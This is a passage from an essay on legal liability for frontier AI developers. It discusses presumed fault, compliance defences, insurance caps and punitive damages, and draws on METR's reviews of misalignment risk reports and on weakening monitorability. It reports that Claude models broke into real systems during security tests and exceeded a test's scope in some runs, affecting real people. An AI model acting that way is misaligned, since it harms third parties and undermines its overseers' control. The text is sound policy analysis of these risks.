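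The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better evidence, because independent experts drafted it. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that sign it agree to assess risks before release, to use outside evaluators in most cases and to report serious incidents, but they still set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control, so it would be little use in a lawsuit over a child's medicine.

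For those large dangers, nobody has a reliable test to put in a standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Good scores may also mean only that training has taught the model to do well on the test.

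The lack of an accepted test is a bigger problem for a compliance defence than for a no-negligence defence, because a court can still assess negligence by asking which precautions were available, what they cost and whether a sensible developer would have taken them. Dosing errors are much easier to test for than loss of control, because pharmacists know the right answers. Good standards may therefore arrive years earlier for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones.

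### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public evidence on whether a developer's documents can establish low risk comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed parts of Anthropic's long published risk reports.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It based its own conclusion partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests.

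To rebut the presumption of fault, a developer has to show that it acted reasonably on what it knew when it released the model. Later evidence that the model was harmless does not show that the developer took care in releasing it.

The October review is a harder test because it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

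In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

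The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Unlike METR, a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care against a particular danger, and it would need to find only that this was more likely than not. A developer that could not confidently rule out misalignment might still meet that standard. Low risk, however, does not prove care, because a model too weak to do much damage would be safe even if its developer were careless.

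The finding about detection weakens a compliance defence the most, because completing a safety assessment proves very little if the assessment would reach the same reassuring conclusion whether the risk was high or low.

Anthropic has since given METR better access. In October, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), it began giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. With this access, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. If even a well-informed reviewer cannot be sure whether the models have crossed a threshold in the company's policy, a court would struggle to decide whether the company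 had complied with the policy.

Giving reviewers access to evidence does not make it public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Such redactions matter less in a lawsuit, where a judge can order a company to disclose confidential documents to the other side's experts.

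Safeguards that exist on paper can also fail without anyone noticing. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses. If somebody had exploited the gap, the company's filtering policy would not have been an adequate answer to the victims' claims.

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because it publishes long reports and lets outsiders criticise them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside the companies, also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. There is no reason to assume that a developer with fewer published faults has better safeguards.

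### How aviation establishes safety

An airline in court can draw on safety evidence that AI companies do not have. Kierans and colleagues describe the certification standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, so an auditor can follow a requirement to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it. In a frontier model, no particular group of parameters corresponds to a rule such as "never exceed the safe dose". An aircraft type also stays in service for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

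After a serious crash, a state agency with flight recorders and legal powers normally investigates, whereas AI companies have largely investigated themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the incidents and widening the search, but Claude carried out part of the final search, so it would not count as independent by the standards of aviation investigation.

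Airlines also have an operating record of tens of millions of flights a year. A popular AI model soon accumulates a large record too, which could be good evidence about common errors. It is much less informative about rare disasters or newly released models.

Certification is fallible even in aviation, where American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Article 21 does not make certification a defence. The presumption for compliance with ICAO's security standards concerns recklessness, and it appears only in a treaty that is not in force. It would be odd to give compliance more weight in AI, where the standards are much less mature.

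### Capped liability on the nuclear model

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes making the developer strictly and exclusively liable for critical AI events, up to a cap. Trout answers the objection that a cap encourages recklessness by arguing that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a cap well above what developers could pay, with compulsory insurance up to it, would be an improvement. If a developer has $20 billion, its victims can recover at most $20 billion under "unlimited" liability. With a $100 billion cap, they could recover up to five times as much if insurers could provide the cover.

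Trout also expects insurers to do work that regulators cannot yet do. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks. Competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can copy, but a pool would keep the benefit. The pool could also inspect developers, advise them and lobby for stricter rules. Trout presents this as a supplement to regulation.

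The scheme's weakness is that a developer pays no more when victims can prove it was careless. Its incentive to prevent harm beyond the cap therefore depends on insurers' inspections and premiums. Catastrophes are too rare to provide useful loss statistics, so Trout expects insurers to model how one might happen. METR's reviews suggest that such modelling is very difficult even with a company's internal documents. If insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, both will pay the same premium. Kierans and colleagues make the related point that the cap in American nuclear law limits compensation but does nothing to limit the harm.

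### Strict liability with punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil addresses disasters that no company or insurer could pay for. He proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages that do not require malice. A court would award the punitive damages after a smaller accident that revealed a risk of an uninsurable disaster.

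Suppose a flaw has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million a year, but the developer can ignore most of it because it could never pay. The same flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident with losses of $10 million. If courts would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer faces the missing expected cost:

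0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

This is the only design discussed here that makes a developer pay for the risk of disasters whose victims it could never compensate. The airline rule has nothing comparable, and Article 29 of the Convention forbids punitive damages.

The strongest reply is that nobody knows the first probability. If it is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the right award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. Expert witnesses would differ by at least a factor of ten, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $10 billion would be a thousand times. If regulators had a credible estimate of the danger, they could use it to stop the release before anyone was hurt.

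### Compliance as an inducement

The best argument for a compliance defence is that it gives companies a reason to submit to outside checks that the law does not require. It also makes their risk easier to insure, because an insurer can verify a certificate more easily than it can predict what a court will think reasonable. Judges also see accidents with hindsight, and they hear from the child with kidney damage but not from the thousands of patients the same model helped. A regulator can weigh both before setting a standard.

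Kierans and colleagues propose a more moderate version, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and a liability cap would encourage them to take part. They cite research on the nuclear industry, based on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. But they also warn that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear governance encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance.

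Governments do not have to offer immunity to get developers to participate. Illinois has made audits of frontier developers compulsory, and the EU and California impose duties without shielding anyone from victims' claims. Where participation is still voluntary, lower insurance premiums and better evidence in court are already incentives. The hindsight argument is stronger, but it supports deference only where a regulator has considered the danger in question.

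A sensible compromise would be to let an independent certificate shift the burden of proof back to the victim, but only for the type of failure that the certifier tested. The developer would lose this benefit if it had withheld relevant information or learned of a new danger. This shift might be justified fairly soon for a medical model that has been thoroughly tested on children's doses. It is not justified yet for loss of control or help with biological weapons, because nobody knows what a good test would be. The developer should pay the lower tier whether or not the burden shifts.

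### When nobody can explain what the model did

Under presumed fault, the developer bears the upper-tier loss if the evidence is inconclusive, as Malaysia Airlines apparently did after MH370. But a developer may be able to prove that it took care without explaining the model's behaviour. It has to show that it took every reasonable precaution, or that those it omitted would have made no difference. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing exactly how they worked, and were not careless if experience showed that the doses were safe. A developer could make a similar argument from extensive tests and a long operating record. Its case would be much weaker if it had released a poorly understood model after a few weeks of testing.

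The rule also gives developers a reason to keep records. In the dosing example, suppose the developer has bought the check, so the chance of an accident is 1 per cent a year, and upper-tier damages from an accident would be $320 million. If poor records leave the developer unable to prove it took care after 30 per cent of accidents, its expected upper-tier cost is $960,000 a year. Better logs that cut that share to 10 per cent would save $640,000 a year. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer might prefer not to have those logs, because victims need them to prove their case.

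Unexplained accidents may become more common. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. If that continues, careful developers will lose more upper-tier cases for lack of evidence, and presumed fault will work more like strict liability. Developers would reasonably call this harsh, but they choose how to build their models and how much to record, and their victims have no say in either.

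### Could a model be a "servant or agent"?

Germanwings would have had no defence after its co-pilot crashed the aircraft, because an airline is responsible for the wrongful acts of its "servants or agents". If the word "agents" in clause 4 of the two-tier AI rule included models, a developer would lose its upper-tier defence whenever its model did something that would be wrongful if a human employee did it, however carefully the developer had trained and tested the model.

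Some scholars favour such a rule. Trout cites work by Anat Lior, who compares AI systems to employees and would apply the same vicarious liability to them. The best argument for it is that patients should not lose protection when a hospital replaces a pharmacist with a model. If a hospital pharmacist carelessly recommends ten times the right dose, the hospital is liable even if it hired and supervised her well.

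Under current law, courts would probably treat a model as equipment, because a servant or agent is normally a legal person. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

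A recent incident shows how much could depend on whether a model is treated as its developer's equipment or its servant. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Suppose one of those people had been injured and sued Anthropic. If the model was equipment, Anthropic could try to prove that it had trained the model carefully and that AISI was responsible for the test conditions. If the model was Anthropic's servant, that evidence would be irrelevant, because a human security tester who did the same would probably have acted wrongfully.

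The comparison with a human is not always so simple. In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet, and Claude's instructions described the targets as a simulation. A human tester with the same instructions might have had a good excuse, at least until the evidence showed that the targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure is plainly a company's fault. The other two are the developer's fault only if better training could have prevented them, unless the law automatically attributes the model's conduct to the developer.

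Treating models as servants would bring the upper tier close to strict liability, since most serious AI incidents involve conduct that would be careless or worse in a human. A legislature that wants that result should enact it explicitly instead of leaving courts to read it into the word "agents". The substitution argument is also stronger against the deployer, which uses the model in place of an employee, than against a developer that may never have heard of the hospital. A statute could therefore hold the hospital to the standard of a competent pharmacist and let the developer defend itself by proving that it built and tested the model with care.
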